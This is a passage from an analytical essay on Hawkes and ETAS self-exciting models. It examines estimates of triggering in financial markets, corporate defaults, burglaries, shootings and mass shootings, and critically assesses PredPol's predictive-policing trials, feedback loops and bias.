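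Lee found that part of a high ratio can come from the way the data are assembled. American shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, and a central processor combines their quotes. When a price rises by a cent, one exchange's new buying price often reaches the processor before another exchange has withdrawn its old selling price. For less than a millisecond the two prices are equal, and the midpoint rises in two steps of half a cent. The model treats the second step as an offspring of the first. Lee derives an approximate rule:

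n in the raw feed ≈ s + n after cleaning × (cleaned events / raw events)

Here s is the share of raw events followed by another event within a millisecond, which was close to one half for these stocks. With s = 0.47 and 46% of events remaining after cleaning, a true ratio of 0.3 would appear as 0.61 and a true ratio of 0.7 as 0.79. Even with no triggering, the raw feed would give 0.47. Across Lee's stocks and months, the raw ratios ranged from 0.62 to 0.83 and the cleaned ones from 0.27 to 0.79. Other markets record prices differently, so the correction doesn't carry over to Bitcoin or electricity, but it is a reason to check how those records were made before reading n as a percentage.

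Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, gives another reason a fitted ratio can be near 1. The ratio n may exceed 1 for short periods, as it does at the start of an epidemic, and then fall back. In simulations where n was 0.65 except for one episode at 1.35, the standard fit gave a median of 0.96, although the true average over time was 0.79. The usual test could not reject the critical value of 1 in 86% of the records. If real markets behave like this, they are usually below the critical value but sometimes exceed it for a few dangerous minutes, which an average over two months hides.

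### Price jumps without news

Bouchaud's side also has evidence besides fitted ratios. Robert Shiller, and separately Stephen LeRoy and Richard Porter, showed in 1981 that share prices move far more than later changes in dividends can justify. In 1989 David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers found that many of the largest daily moves in the American market came without important news. In 2008 Armand Joulin, Bouchaud and colleagues compared sudden jumps in the prices of individual shares with news feeds, and concluded that news explained few of them.

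Jumps with and without news also look different. *Riding Wavelets* (2024) describes a classification by Riccardo Marcaccioli and colleagues in which jumps that follow news have little activity before them and a lot afterwards. Jumps without news are nearly symmetric, with activity building up before the jump much as it dies away after it. A self-exciting model predicts this build-up for a large cluster, and a sudden surprise would not produce it.

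Both kinds of evidence depend on knowing what counts as news. *Riding Wavelets* warns that the labels can miss relevant news, and that a jump can look symmetric if traders partly anticipated the announcement. In *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (2026), a language model linked more than 95% of jumps in the whole American market to a news story. The model could answer that no news plausibly caused a jump, which limits forced matches. But some story is nearly always available, and a plausible link doesn't prove that the story caused the jump. The study's strongest evidence is that about 68% of the jumps it linked to economic news fell within the scheduled release times, which don't depend on the model's judgement.

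The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem. The 95% figure is for the whole market, where interest rates and wars matter to everyone, whereas Joulin and colleagues looked at single companies, for which the 2026 study also describes the evidence as mixed. Many single-share jumps probably start without news. That supports reflexivity but not n = 1, since a ratio of 0.5 would also produce large clusters now and then. News can also start a burst that traders then amplify, so a link to news doesn't show that every price change in the burst was a response to it.

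A regulator who believes the high ratios will want to interrupt the chain of price changes by halting or slowing trading. On 24 June 2016, when the result of the British referendum on leaving the European Union reached the markets, an automatic halt stopped trading in the Nikkei future. For that session, Omi and colleagues' fit with a bend every 30 minutes gives n = 0.84, so preventing one price change would prevent more than five others. Their most flexible fit gives 0.47, so it would prevent fewer than one. If the price was mainly adjusting to the referendum, the halt postponed the adjustment and kept people who wanted to sell from selling. Neither number is enough to justify a policy. A tax on transactions has also been proposed to calm markets, but Hardiman and colleagues, who believed the high ratios, noted that most academic studies expect it to make prices more volatile.

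### Do company failures spread?

Companies also fail in clusters. One firm's default may ruin its suppliers and lenders, which economists call contagion, or a recession may weaken many firms at once. In 2007 Sanjiv Das, Darrell Duffie and colleagues tested whether shared risk factors could fully explain the clusters in American defaults from 1979 to 2004. They estimated each firm's changing risk from measured factors, such as its share price and interest rates, and then rescaled time, much as Ogata had done for earthquakes. The defaults were still somewhat more clustered than independent events would be. The extra clustering could come from contagion or from a shared factor that nobody had measured.

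David Lando and Mads Stenbo Nielsen repeated the test in 2010 on almost the same defaults with a different formula for risk, and the excess clustering was no longer significant. They also showed that the test can miss contagion. If a supplier's largest customer fails, the supplier's share price falls, and the formula raises its estimated risk before it defaults. The test then treats the default as fully explained by a risk factor, although the customer's failure caused it.

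In 2018 Shahriar Azizpour, Kay Giesecke and Gustavo Schwenkler put measured factors, an unmeasured shared factor and a self-exciting term into one model. They found strong evidence of contagion after allowing for the factors. This is the most complete of the three tests, but the result still depends on the form they assumed for the unmeasured factor.

Pijpers and Diemer (2026), in *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data*, studied Dutch business bankruptcies from 2009 to 2024. They counted by court day because Dutch courts declare most bankruptcies on Tuesdays, so the raw dates would bunch even if firms failed independently. Ordinary differences between sectors explained most of the variation, and differences between years explained less. Adding data on how much sectors buy from one another improved the fit further. That improvement could reflect contagion between trading sectors,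 but such sectors also tend to suffer from the same downturns.

A bank deciding how much capital to hold mainly needs to know how many borrowers are likely to default together, so the cause matters little to it. A government considering a rescue does need to know the cause. If each default directly triggered 0.2 others, a hypothetical figure, saving one firm would prevent 1.25 defaults on average, including its own, and more if the firm had unusually many creditors. Such contagion would also be a reason to limit how much a bank may lend to any one borrower. If a recession caused the cluster of defaults, saving a firm prevents only its own, and the same money might do more good as support for the whole economy.

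## Refitting the model to crime records

Police commanders, like governments deciding whether to rescue a company, have reason to care whether one event causes another. If one burglary leads to another, preventing the first prevents both. Since 2011 researchers have fitted self-exciting models to burglaries, gunshots and mass shootings, and their estimates of the branching ratio n range from 0.017 to 0.90. Some of that variation is probably real, because burglars and mass shooters behave differently, but much of it comes from how researchers model the background and which crimes are recorded.

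### A kernel with no assumed shape

When Mohler and colleagues fitted the model to burglary in 2011, they borrowed both the equation and the fitting method from seismology. In *Extending Earthquakes’ Reach Through Cascading*, Marsan and Lengliné (2008) had estimated the kernel without assuming a particular form, such as a power law or an exponential. They divided the time since an earlier earthquake and the distance from it into bins, and gave the kernel a separate value in each bin.

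At the start, every possible cause of an earthquake counts equally. The tenth earthquake in the record gets ten weights of one-tenth, one for each of the nine earlier earthquakes and one for the background. The computer then adds up the weights of all the pairs in each bin and divides by the number of possible parents, which gives the kernel's value there. It recalculates the weights with this kernel and repeats both steps until the weights stop changing. Suppose a record of 1,000 burglaries has 300 pairs within a day and 100 metres of each other, with an average weight of 0.2. That bin holds 60 offspring, so it adds 0.06 to n.

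Marsan and Lengliné tested the method on 40 simulated ETAS records with a true n of 0.9. The true background rate was 0.25 and the average estimate was 0.248. They then applied the method to 6,190 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in southern California. The kernel came out close to the Omori law, although nothing in the method required that. Seismologists had known the law for a century, so the match was a check on the result.

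The method still assumes that the effects of earlier events add up, that earthquakes of the same size have the same average effect, and that events not triggered by earlier ones occur at a constant rate. Seismologists can relax the last assumption to study swarms driven by fluid or slow slip, according to *Model Independent Stochastic Declustering*, a web page from Marsan's institute, ISTerre.

### Burglaries in Los Angeles

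Mohler and colleagues applied their version to 5,376 burglaries that Los Angeles police recorded in an 18 by 18 kilometre area in 2004 and 2005. Most bins would have been nearly empty, so in each round they drew one random family tree and smoothed the result. In the tree they report, 706 of the burglaries (13.1%) were triggered by earlier ones, which puts n at about 0.13. The extra risk reached 50 to 100 metres from a burgled house, mostly along streets, and about 63% of the triggered burglaries hit the same house as the burglary that triggered them.

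The extra risk also had a small bump at about seven days, perhaps because burglars or their victims keep weekly routines. After seven to ten days it fell to an intermediate level and stayed there for several hundred days. A burglar's memory of a good target might last that long, but a flag, meaning a house that was easy to burgle all along, would also produce a plateau. The model's background cannot isolate such a house because Mohler and colleagues smoothed it over the distance to the 15th nearest background burglary, which is roughly half a kilometre at the average density. If one house on a street has a bad lock, most of its repeat burglaries will therefore be attributed to triggering.

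Their background could rise and fall over time, but only for the whole area at once, and they write that they neglected local fluctuations. A crew that works one district for a month is such a fluctuation, so the kernel would absorb its burglaries too. They tested the method on five simulated records with a true n of 0.2 and got estimates between 0.197 and 0.210. But the simulated town had no crews and no bad locks, so the test shows only that the method works when burglaries follow the model.

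The self-exciting model forecast burglaries better than a hotspot map, but this is not evidence for contagion, because the map also assumed contagion. The map added up a fading kernel for every burglary of the previous two months within 400 metres, and it had no background rate. For each day of 2005, both methods flagged a tenth of the area, in cells of 200 by 200 metres. The cells flagged by the self-exciting model contained 660 of 2,627 burglaries (25%), and those flagged by the map contained 547 (21%). Mohler and colleagues attribute the difference to the self-exciting model's background rate.

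A second comparison used the settings that would have caught the most burglaries that year. The map did best with 39 weeks of data instead of eight, which makes it much more like a fixed map of bad places. The self-exciting model still caught more burglaries at every share of the area flagged, though its lead was sometimes smaller.

A plain count of past crimes would have been a more informative comparison. Benslimane (2014) made that comparison in *Étude critique d’un système d’analyse prédictive appliqué à la criminalité*, a student report from Grenoble, for a later model that Mohler had fitted to homicides and gun crime in Chicago. Benslimane ranked boxes of 150 by 150 metres by their number of past crimes and updated the ranking every day. Scores ran from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. With up to 500 of some 26,900 boxes flagged, the ranking scored 0.541 and Mohler's model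 0.542. With 250 to 500 flagged, the range proposed for use in Chicago, the ranking scored 0.559 and the model 0.557. The uncertainty was about 0.01, partly because Benslimane had to read the model's results off a published graph. Benbouzid points out in *Who Benefits from the Crime?* that comparing scores is a limited test, but the model's makers had based their case on it.

### Marsan's test on Chicago burglaries

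David Marsan doubted that the model could beat a smoothed hotspot map because of a test he ran on Chicago's burglaries in 2015, at Benbouzid's request. In the best model, triggering accounted for 1.7% of events. If that is the true value of n, preventing 100 burglaries would prevent fewer than two others, compared with about 15 if the Los Angeles estimate is right.

Marsan also made a simpler plot, without a model, of the average distance between an event and the next one, the one after that, and so on. If events trigger others nearby, consecutive events lie close together, and the distance grows as more events come in between. His earthquake data showed this trend, but the burglary data did not. The average distance also differed between 2014 and 2015, so a model fitted to one year would start the next with the wrong map. Marsan thought burglars had probably changed how they worked. He added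 that burglars may also react to patrols that follow a forecast, so the forecast changes the pattern it is meant to predict.

In his emailed reply, Mohler conceded that n varied from 0 to 0.5 between cities and types of crime. He also wrote that analysts should choose a model by cross-validation, which means fitting it to part of the record and scoring it on the rest, and that a simpler model might well score better. He suspected that Marsan's version, with more than 30 parameters, had overfitted, meaning that it fitted chance features of the training data. He suggested constraining it more or fixing the shape of part of it. He agreed that the change between years was important and said a changing background was one big difference between crime and earthquakes. He had tried to allow for it in his 2011 model, and analysts often add the season and other outside predictors. But he called separating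 contagion from outside fluctuations a "somewhat open problem".

The overfitting charge is a fair explanation of poor forecasts, but it explains the 1.7% less well. A kernel with too many free values tends to make accidental clusters look like triggering, so overfitting should, if anything, have raised the figure. The time-varying background is also only a partial answer, because in the 2011 model it raises or lowers the rate across the whole map at once, and Marsan had found that the burglaries were distributed differently in space as well as in time. The version that Mohler and colleagues later tested with the police had a background that did not change over time.

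The company's slogan was "More Than a Hotspot Tool", and contagion was the part that went beyond a hotspot map. At the low end of Mohler's range of 0 to 0.5, where n is close to 0, a police force therefore gets only a hotspot map.

### Two standards for a good model

Marsan judges a model by the process it reveals, whereas Mohler's group judged it by the crimes it predicted. Marsan thought the Californians were "driving blind". He told Benbouzid that when a model works one year and fails the next, a statistician just makes it more flexible, whatever the reason for the failure. The Chicago police might have started counting differently, or the contagion itself might have changed. If the contagion had changed, the kernel was wrong, and adding a time term to the background would only hide the problem.

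Benbouzid traces the two standards partly to what happens when a forecast fails. Seismologists forecast an earthquake at Parkfield, California, for 1988, but it happened in 2004. A false earthquake alarm can empty a city needlessly, and a missed earthquake can kill people who thought they were safe. Sending a patrol to a quiet street does little harm, and if no crime occurs there, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the police car scared the burglar off. Sean Malinowski, the first Los Angeles police captain to use the program, told Benbouzid, "If honestly done, there are no bad predictions in crime control."

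Seismologists disagree about this, as Marsan admitted, and some care only about prediction. Marsan's standard would not have settled what causes burglary either. He can learn from the kernel's shape because he can compare it with the physics of faults, but in burglary a smooth decay over ten days might come from returning burglars or from crews that stay for ten days. When models are compared by how many crimes they catch, a good hotspot map should be among them, and the winning model's n should not be used to calculate how many crimes a patrol prevents.

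### Gunshots in Washington

In 2012, police in Washington, D.C., recorded 614 assaults with firearms, while microphones covering only part of the city recorded 5,385 gunshot incidents. The system locates a shot by comparing when its sound reaches several microphones, so the record does not depend on anyone calling the police.

Loeffler and Flaxman used this record for 2010 to 2012 to test the idea that gun violence spreads like a disease. They removed the days around New Year and the Fourth of July and merged shots less than a minute and 100 metres apart, which left 9,410 shootings. The fitted n was 0.13, with a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.13, so a hundred shootings would directly trigger 13 more, and those 13 would trigger one or two. Nearly all of the triggered shootings would come within half an hour and 500 metres. The extra risk reached about 126 metres and lasted about 10 minutes. Other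 choices for smoothing the background gave 130 to 210 metres and 12 to 20 minutes.

Loeffler and Flaxman interpret this as single gunfights, in which someone shoots back or the same person fires again nearby. Some of this may well be triggering in the causal sense, since return fire is a response to an earlier shot. But it leaves the police only minutes to intervene, and it gives little support to programmes that try to stop revenge attacks over the following days or weeks.

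The evidence against a general epidemic is stronger than the evidence against revenge shootings. The model's kernel has a single decay time, and hundreds of short gunfights set it at ten minutes. A smaller number of revenge shootings several days later would hardly have changed it. Revenge may also follow gang rivalries rather than the distance between streets, as Loeffler and Flaxman and the Los Angeles group both point out. Loeffler and Flaxman find it intriguing that Washington's police had classed 14% of homicides as retaliatory, close to their 13%. But the two figures measure different things, because their model would count a revenge killing a week later as background.

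Earlier studies, most of which used the Knox test, had found that shootings cluster over much longer periods. In this test, an analyst chooses cutoffs for distance and time, counts the pairs of shootings that fall within both, and compares the count with what would be expected if times and places were unrelated. In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and George Rengert had found more shootings than expected within one block and two weeks of an earlier one.

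Loeffler and Flaxman ran the test on their own data with cutoffs of 134 metres and 11 minutes, and got a result that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. They got the same answer with cutoffs of 2 kilometres and 14 days, although their model had found no triggering on that scale. This happened because the count is cumulative, so the 14-day count also includes shots fired five minutes apart.

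The 9,410 shootings form about 44 million pairs. If a tenth of these lie within 2 kilometres (an invented share) and 2.5% within 14 days, about 110,000 pairs should be close on both by chance, give or take a few hundred. Loeffler and Flaxman's model classifies 1,255 shootings as triggered, and each adds at least one extra close pair with the shooting that triggered it. These extra pairs are enough to reject chance, even if every burst of gunfire ended within minutes. The Philadelphia result could have the same explanation, because its window also includes pairs that are minutes apart. Adding lower limits on time and distance would help, but the analyst would then have four cutoffs to search, and some combination would be likely to look significant by luck.

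### Atlanta and mass shootings

Dong and Xie (2024), in *Atlanta Gun Violence Modeling via Nonstationary Spatio-temporal Point Processes*, fitted a more elaborate model to 15,940 reported gunshot incidents between May 2021 and May 2023. The model's background rate varies by location with census figures such as population and income, but stays fixed over time. A neural network lets the kernel reach further, or in a different direction, in some parts of the city than in others. They then forecast the weekly number of incidents in each of 242 neighbourhoods for about six weeks.

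| Forecast | Average error per neighbourhood and week |
|---|---|
| Dong and Xie's model | 0.572 |
| ARIMA, a standard method for a series of counts | 0.625 |
| Last week's number again | 0.679 |
| ETAS with the same kernel everywhere | 0.792 |

The ordinary earthquake model did worse than repeating last week's number. Dong and Xie attribute their model's advantage over it to the flexible kernel, but they do not test the kernel separately from the census-based background. The Pittsburgh study had shown how much a better background alone can change a fit. Atlanta's gunfire also surges around holidays, which a background fixed in time cannot follow, so some of the surge probably ends up in the kernel. In Washington, including the holidays more than tripled n. Dong and Xie leave separating census factors from contagion to future work.

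The effect of assuming a constant background rate is clearest for mass shootings. *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes* (Boyd and Molyneux, 2022) applied Marsan and Lengliné's method to four American lists that use different definitions of a mass shooting.

| List | What it counts | Events | n | Part of n within 13 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign, 2005–2013 | 3 or more people shot | 477 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
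| Stanford, 1999–2016 | 3 or more people shot | 262 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Gun Violence Archive, 2012–2019 | 4 or more people shot | 2,024 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Mother Jones, 1999–2020 | 3 or more people killed (4 in earlier years) | 92 | 0.46 | 0.004 |

In 2015 Sherry Towers and colleagues fitted a model with a fixed kernel shape to several lists of American killings and shootings. They found that each mass killing, with four or more dead, incited an average of at least 0.30 others over about 13 days, but they found no significant contagion in the Brady list. Boyd and Molyneux's estimate of 0.90 for that list would mean that preventing one mass shooting prevents about ten, including that one.

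Most of that 0.90 comes from triggering after long delays, which is where a slow change in the underlying rate would show up. About 40% of the Mother Jones events fall in the last five years of the list. With a constant background rate, the model can explain such a rise only by treating earlier shootings as causes of others months or years later. Boyd and Molyneux suggest letting the background rate vary in future work, and their check of the Brady fit showed an unexplained bump between 2008 and 2010.

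They favour the explanation that news coverage inspires imitators, which fits their finding that distance hardly matters, since the news is national. If coverage does inspire imitators, the worst shootings should trigger the most further shootings, because they get the most coverage. But in all four lists, the group with the most victims triggered fewer further shootings than the group with the fewest. Although the uncertainty on those figures is too wide to rule out imitation, they make it hard to treat 0.90, or even 0.46, as a measure of it.

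### Crimes missing from the record

Every record except the microphone data depends on someone telling the police. Loeffler and Flaxman cite an estimate that people report no more than a quarter to a third of illegal gunfire. If a burglary goes unreported or happens just outside the map, any burglaries it triggered have no recorded parent, so the model is likely to count them as background.

Seismologists can measure this effect by leaving small earthquakes out of the data. Marsan and Lengliné's method classed 19.5% of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more as background. When they kept only magnitude 4 and above, the share rose to 32%, and at magnitude 5 and above it rose to 68%. The remaining earthquakes had the same causes as before, but the data no longer included the small ones that had triggered many of them.

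A formula gives a rough idea of how much unreported crime lowers the estimate of n. The long-window estimate comes from F, the variance of event counts divided by their mean, which equals 1/(1 − n)². If each crime has the same chance p of being recorded, independently of the others, the ratio falls to 1 + p(F − 1). With a true n of 0.5, F is 4. If people report a third of the crimes, the ratio drops to 2 and the estimate of n to 0.29. Analysts would then expect stopping one burglary to prevent 1.4 in total, including the first, when the true figure is 2.

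Two districts with identical crime can therefore seem to differ in contagion if people report different shares of it. With a true n of 0.5 in both, the estimate is 0.46 where people report 80% of crimes and 0.21 where they report 20%. Differences in reporting may explain some of the variation in n between cities and some of the variation in the kernel across Atlanta, where the police learn of much gunfire from emergency calls.

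But missing reports cannot explain Marsan's 1.7%. By the same formula, a true n of 0.5 would shrink to 0.017 only if about 1% of burglaries were recorded. Even if the true n were 0.13, as in Los Angeles, the reporting rate would have to be about 11%. Either burglaries in Chicago really triggered few others, or the two analyses divided the clusters between background and kernel differently.

Reports can also raise n. Loeffler and Flaxman refitted their model to Washington's emergency calls about gunfire. If callers reported a random third of the shootings, n should have dropped from 0.13 to about 0.05. Instead, n was 0.15, and the reach grew from 126 to 221 metres. They think the agreement with the sensors reflects a high rate of reporting. Another possibility is that several people called about the same shots from different streets, which would look like one shooting setting off others nearby.

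People in different places also report crime at different rates. Surveys of the public show that some victims don't report crimes because they expect nothing from the police, and Benbouzid notes that this depends on where they live and on their past dealings with officers. PredPol's program did not correct for these differences. Benbouzid thinks the greater danger is that the program sends too few patrols to places where people have stopped calling the police, whereas many activists feared that it would send too many to poor districts.

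## Police field trials and deployed systems

The estimates of triggering from Los Angeles, Chicago and Washington all came from observational data. When police act on a forecast, researchers can estimate how much crime there would have been if the police had acted differently, which no record contains. This requires randomizing when or where police act, because a fall in crime might otherwise be due to the weather or a new police chief. Even a randomized trial measures only the effect of the whole action, not which part of the forecast was useful.

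### Two maps a day

Mohler and colleagues ran trials of their ETAS forecast between November 2011 and April 2013. Each day the program and a crime analyst separately marked 20 boxes for each patrol shift. Officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police then received one of the two maps at random. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Officers went to the boxes when they had time between calls and policed them as they saw fit. They received the program's map on 249 days and the analyst's on 261.

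Officers in Kent never received either map, so this silent test compared the forecasts without patrols affecting the outcome. The Southwest division of Los Angeles provided a similar test, because each map could be scored on the days when officers had the other one.

| Area | Crimes inside the program's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes | Share of the area inside boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
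| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.11% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.12% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.32% |

The analysts had spent between an hour and a half and four hours a day on their maps. In Los Angeles they mostly put boxes where crimes had just happened, and in Kent near the homes and workplaces of known prolific offenders. Mohler and colleagues later found that a simple ranking by the past seven days of crime would have captured about as many crimes as the analysts did and fewer than the program. They did not test a ranking by a full year of crimes, the data behind the program's background rate. The silent tests are therefore good evidence that the program beat the analysts and maps of recent crimes, but they don't show that its kernel adds anything to a map covering a longer period.

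### The 7.4% fall in crime

The best-known result of the trials is that patrols using the program's map reduced crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues got this figure by fitting a straight line to the program's days, relating the number of crimes in a division to the minutes officers spent in the boxes, rather than by comparing those days with the analysts' days. Each additional 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average of roughly ten hours of patrol a day, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of 58, or 7.4%. On the analysts' days the line was less than half as steep, and its slope could have been due to chance.

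The trial randomly assigned the maps but not the time officers spent in the boxes. On a day with many burglaries, officers answer more calls and have less time for the boxes, so the line relating crime to patrol time would slope downwards even if the patrols deterred nobody. Mohler and colleagues infer from the lengths of the stops that incoming calls determined how much free time officers had.

The size of the effect is also odd. On days when officers in Southwest did not have the program's map, its boxes contained 46 crimes in 117 days, or fewer than three a week. Patrols in such boxes could prevent 4.3 crimes a week only if they also deterred much crime outside them. This is possible, since earlier studies of hotspot patrols found that the benefit spreads to nearby streets, but it would be a large effect for a few hours of patrol.

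The random draw does allow a fair comparison of total crime on the two kinds of day. In Foothill, the paper's tables count 346 crimes on 62 days with the program's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the figures are 8.7 and 8.9 crimes a day. The Southwest totals leave out some of the analyst's shifts, so they can't be compared. The extra benefit claimed for the program would amount to about one crime every three days in each division. Daily totals ranged from 1 to 18, so the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) estimate a 3.5% fall on the analysts' days and acknowledge that the data are too imprecise to conclude that the program's 7.4% is larger.

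There is no such figure for Kent, because no officer acted on the maps. *What Works in American Policing*, a July 2026 overview from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, nevertheless credits the Kent trials with a fall in crime too.

The paper discloses that five of its seven authors had ties to PredPol. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded the company, and three others sat on its board of advisers. The remaining two worked for the police forces in the trials. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places* rates the study "very rigorous" and the method effective. The ties are no reason to doubt the random draw, but they do call for care with the 7.4%, which depends on how the authors chose to analyse the data. The company also shaped the wider evidence. According to Benbouzid, a leaked contract shows that it offered early customers a 60% discount in return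 for promoting the product.

### Patrols and the question of triggering

Even if the fall in crime was real, it would support sending patrols to the boxes without showing that burglaries trigger one another, because patrols can deter burglars whether or not they do. A model with no triggering, in which each box has its own fixed rate, would have picked many of the same boxes. On average, 97% of the program's boxes in Southwest reappeared the next day and 62% were still there after thirty days, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. Mohler and colleagues write that contagion and differences between places are only implicit in their model.

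The analysis also assumed that days were independent. If burglaries trigger burglaries, a burglary that a patrol prevents on Monday lowers the risk on Tuesday and for some days after. Tuesday's map was equally likely to be the program's or the analyst's, so both would share the benefit and the comparison would not reveal it.

A trial could test whether burglaries trigger further burglaries by patrolling randomly chosen boxes for a day, then leaving them alone and counting the burglaries that residents report there over the following weeks. Mohler and colleagues cite evidence that a patrol deters crime for about two hours. If there is no triggering, burglary should therefore return to its usual level almost at once. If there is, burglary should stay lower for as long as the prevented burglaries would have kept triggering others.

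The difficulty is the size of the trial needed. If the patrols do prevent 4.3 crimes a week and n = 0.5, they would prevent another 4.3 later on, and a trial in one division could probably detect this with about 25 weeks of patrols and 25 without. If n = 0.13, the 2011 estimate for Los Angeles, they would prevent only about 0.6 more, while a division's weekly total varies by seven or eight through chance alone. On a rough calculation, detecting that effect would take all 21 divisions two years. Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, found that a predictive policing trial in Philadelphia struggled to detect effects, although the city had more property crime than Chicago or Los Angeles. A police force might reasonably decide against such a large trial, since triggering that weak would hardly change what its patrols achieve.

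### How patrols change the record

A crime forecast can change both the crime, as Marsan pointed out, and the record of it, whereas an earthquake forecast changes neither the faults nor the seismometers. The fitted branching ratio n falls if patrols deter burglars from a street just after a burglary, because the follow-up burglaries never enter the record. It rises if patrols discover offences that nobody would have reported.

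An invented example shows how discovery alone can make a record self-exciting. In one neighbourhood, people commit one drug offence a day at a constant rate, and no offence leads to another. The police record 5% of the offences on ordinary days and 25% on days with a patrol. Each recorded offence raises the chance of a patrol by ten percentage points on each of the next 20 days. One recorded offence therefore brings two extra patrol days on average, each adding 0.2 recorded offences, so each entry in the record directly leads to 0.4 further entries. An analyst would estimate n = 0.4, although n is 0 for the offences themselves.

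The analyst would be right that entries lead to more entries, since deleting one would mean fewer later on. A trial meant to detect triggering therefore has to count crimes using a source that patrols don't affect, such as victims' reports or surveys.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated this loop with real data. They used drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, recorded in 2010. Two areas with mostly non-white and poor residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. They then estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents that matches the census. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city.

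Next, Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police data for every day of 2011. It flagged mostly the map squares that were already over-represented in that data, so Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Finally, they simulated the effect of patrols on the data by adding 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm had sent a patrol and feeding the result into the next day's forecast. The gap between the predicted crime rates in targeted and untargeted squares then widened over the year.

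This loop exaggerates the difference between places, but only up to a limit. If police target the same squares every day, recorded crime and forecasts for those squares both end up about 20% higher.

### The urn with two neighbourhoods

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a case in which police record only the crimes they find themselves. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

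When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of the patrols is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100%, and early luck determines which. The officer's log then looks exactly like the log from a town whose neighbourhoods really differ. This is the equivalence of contagion and heterogeneity again, except that here the police create the contagion.

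If the rates differ at all, the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and 11% in B. With rates this close, the shift takes a very long time. Ignoring random variation, B's count grows as A's count to the power 1.1, so when the log holds 1,000 crimes from A, it holds about 2,000 from B. For B to get 90% of the patrols, the officer would have to find more than three billion crimes in A.

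Patrols concentrate in one area quickly when the areas differ more and the urn slowly loses its old balls. Ensign and colleagues used Lum and Isaac's data for two areas of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The first should get 57% of the patrols, but in simulations of 1,000 days it ended up with all of them.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they arrive regardless of where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula puts the first area's share at about 60% instead of the correct 57%. When the first area is compared with a quieter one that has 2.36 incidents a day, the formula gives 66% instead of 61%.

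Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding discovered crimes more often where patrols go more often. If an officer visits A on 90% of days and B on 10%, the filter drops 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those in B. With equal crime rates, A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the data no longer favour A. When they filtered the data going into PredPol's algorithm this way, its forecasts varied around the correct shares. Without the filter, they fluctuated wildly from run to run. The method assumes that officers and residents notice and report crime equally well in both places, which is probably not true in a real city.

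### The developers' reply

Brantingham and colleagues answer that place-based systems learn mostly from crimes that victims report, such as burglary and robbery, not from arrests. Any feedback loop would then lead patrols towards places where residents call the police. Drug crime is a poor stand-in for burglary because few victims report it and the police find most of it themselves.

In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the Oakland data included incidents without an arrest, and that reports from the public are also uneven across a city. That is true, but uneven reporting is a different problem from the feedback loop. It distorts the map from the start, whereas the loop needs patrols to add to the record. The loop is probably weak for burglary and car theft, the crimes in the Los Angeles trials.

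Brantingham and colleagues also compared arrests in the Los Angeles trials on days when officers used the program's map and days when they used an analyst's. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly. Inside the boxes, the police made about twice as many arrests with the program's map, roughly in line with the greater number of crimes there. But both maps could have sent officers to the same over-policed streets, and Brantingham and colleagues could not test whether arrests were biased to begin with. They also had no data on stops and searches. A program trained on arrests would send still more patrols to the boxes because of the doubled arrests there, and they are pessimistic about such uses.

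### PredPol in daily use

Most of PredPol's customers had weaker evidence than the Los Angeles trials provided. The R Street Institute reports that in Atlanta, crime fell by 8% and 9% in two zones that tried the software in 2013 and rose elsewhere, but the zones were not chosen at random. A randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime, but it tested the police department's own model, so the result is stronger evidence against place-based forecasting than against ETAS. The Los Angeles police's inspector general found too little data to show that PredPol had reduced crime, and the department stopped using the software in 2020.

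The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked the software in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Reporters compared 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018 with the crimes reported to the police. They left out the few boxes that officers had visited, because the visits might have deterred crimes that the software had correctly predicted. A prediction counted as correct if the predicted type of crime happened in the box during a shift of just over 11 hours. Fewer than 100 predictions (under 0.5%) were correct, and the rate for burglary was 0.1%. The company, by then called Geolitica, did not respond to requests for comment.

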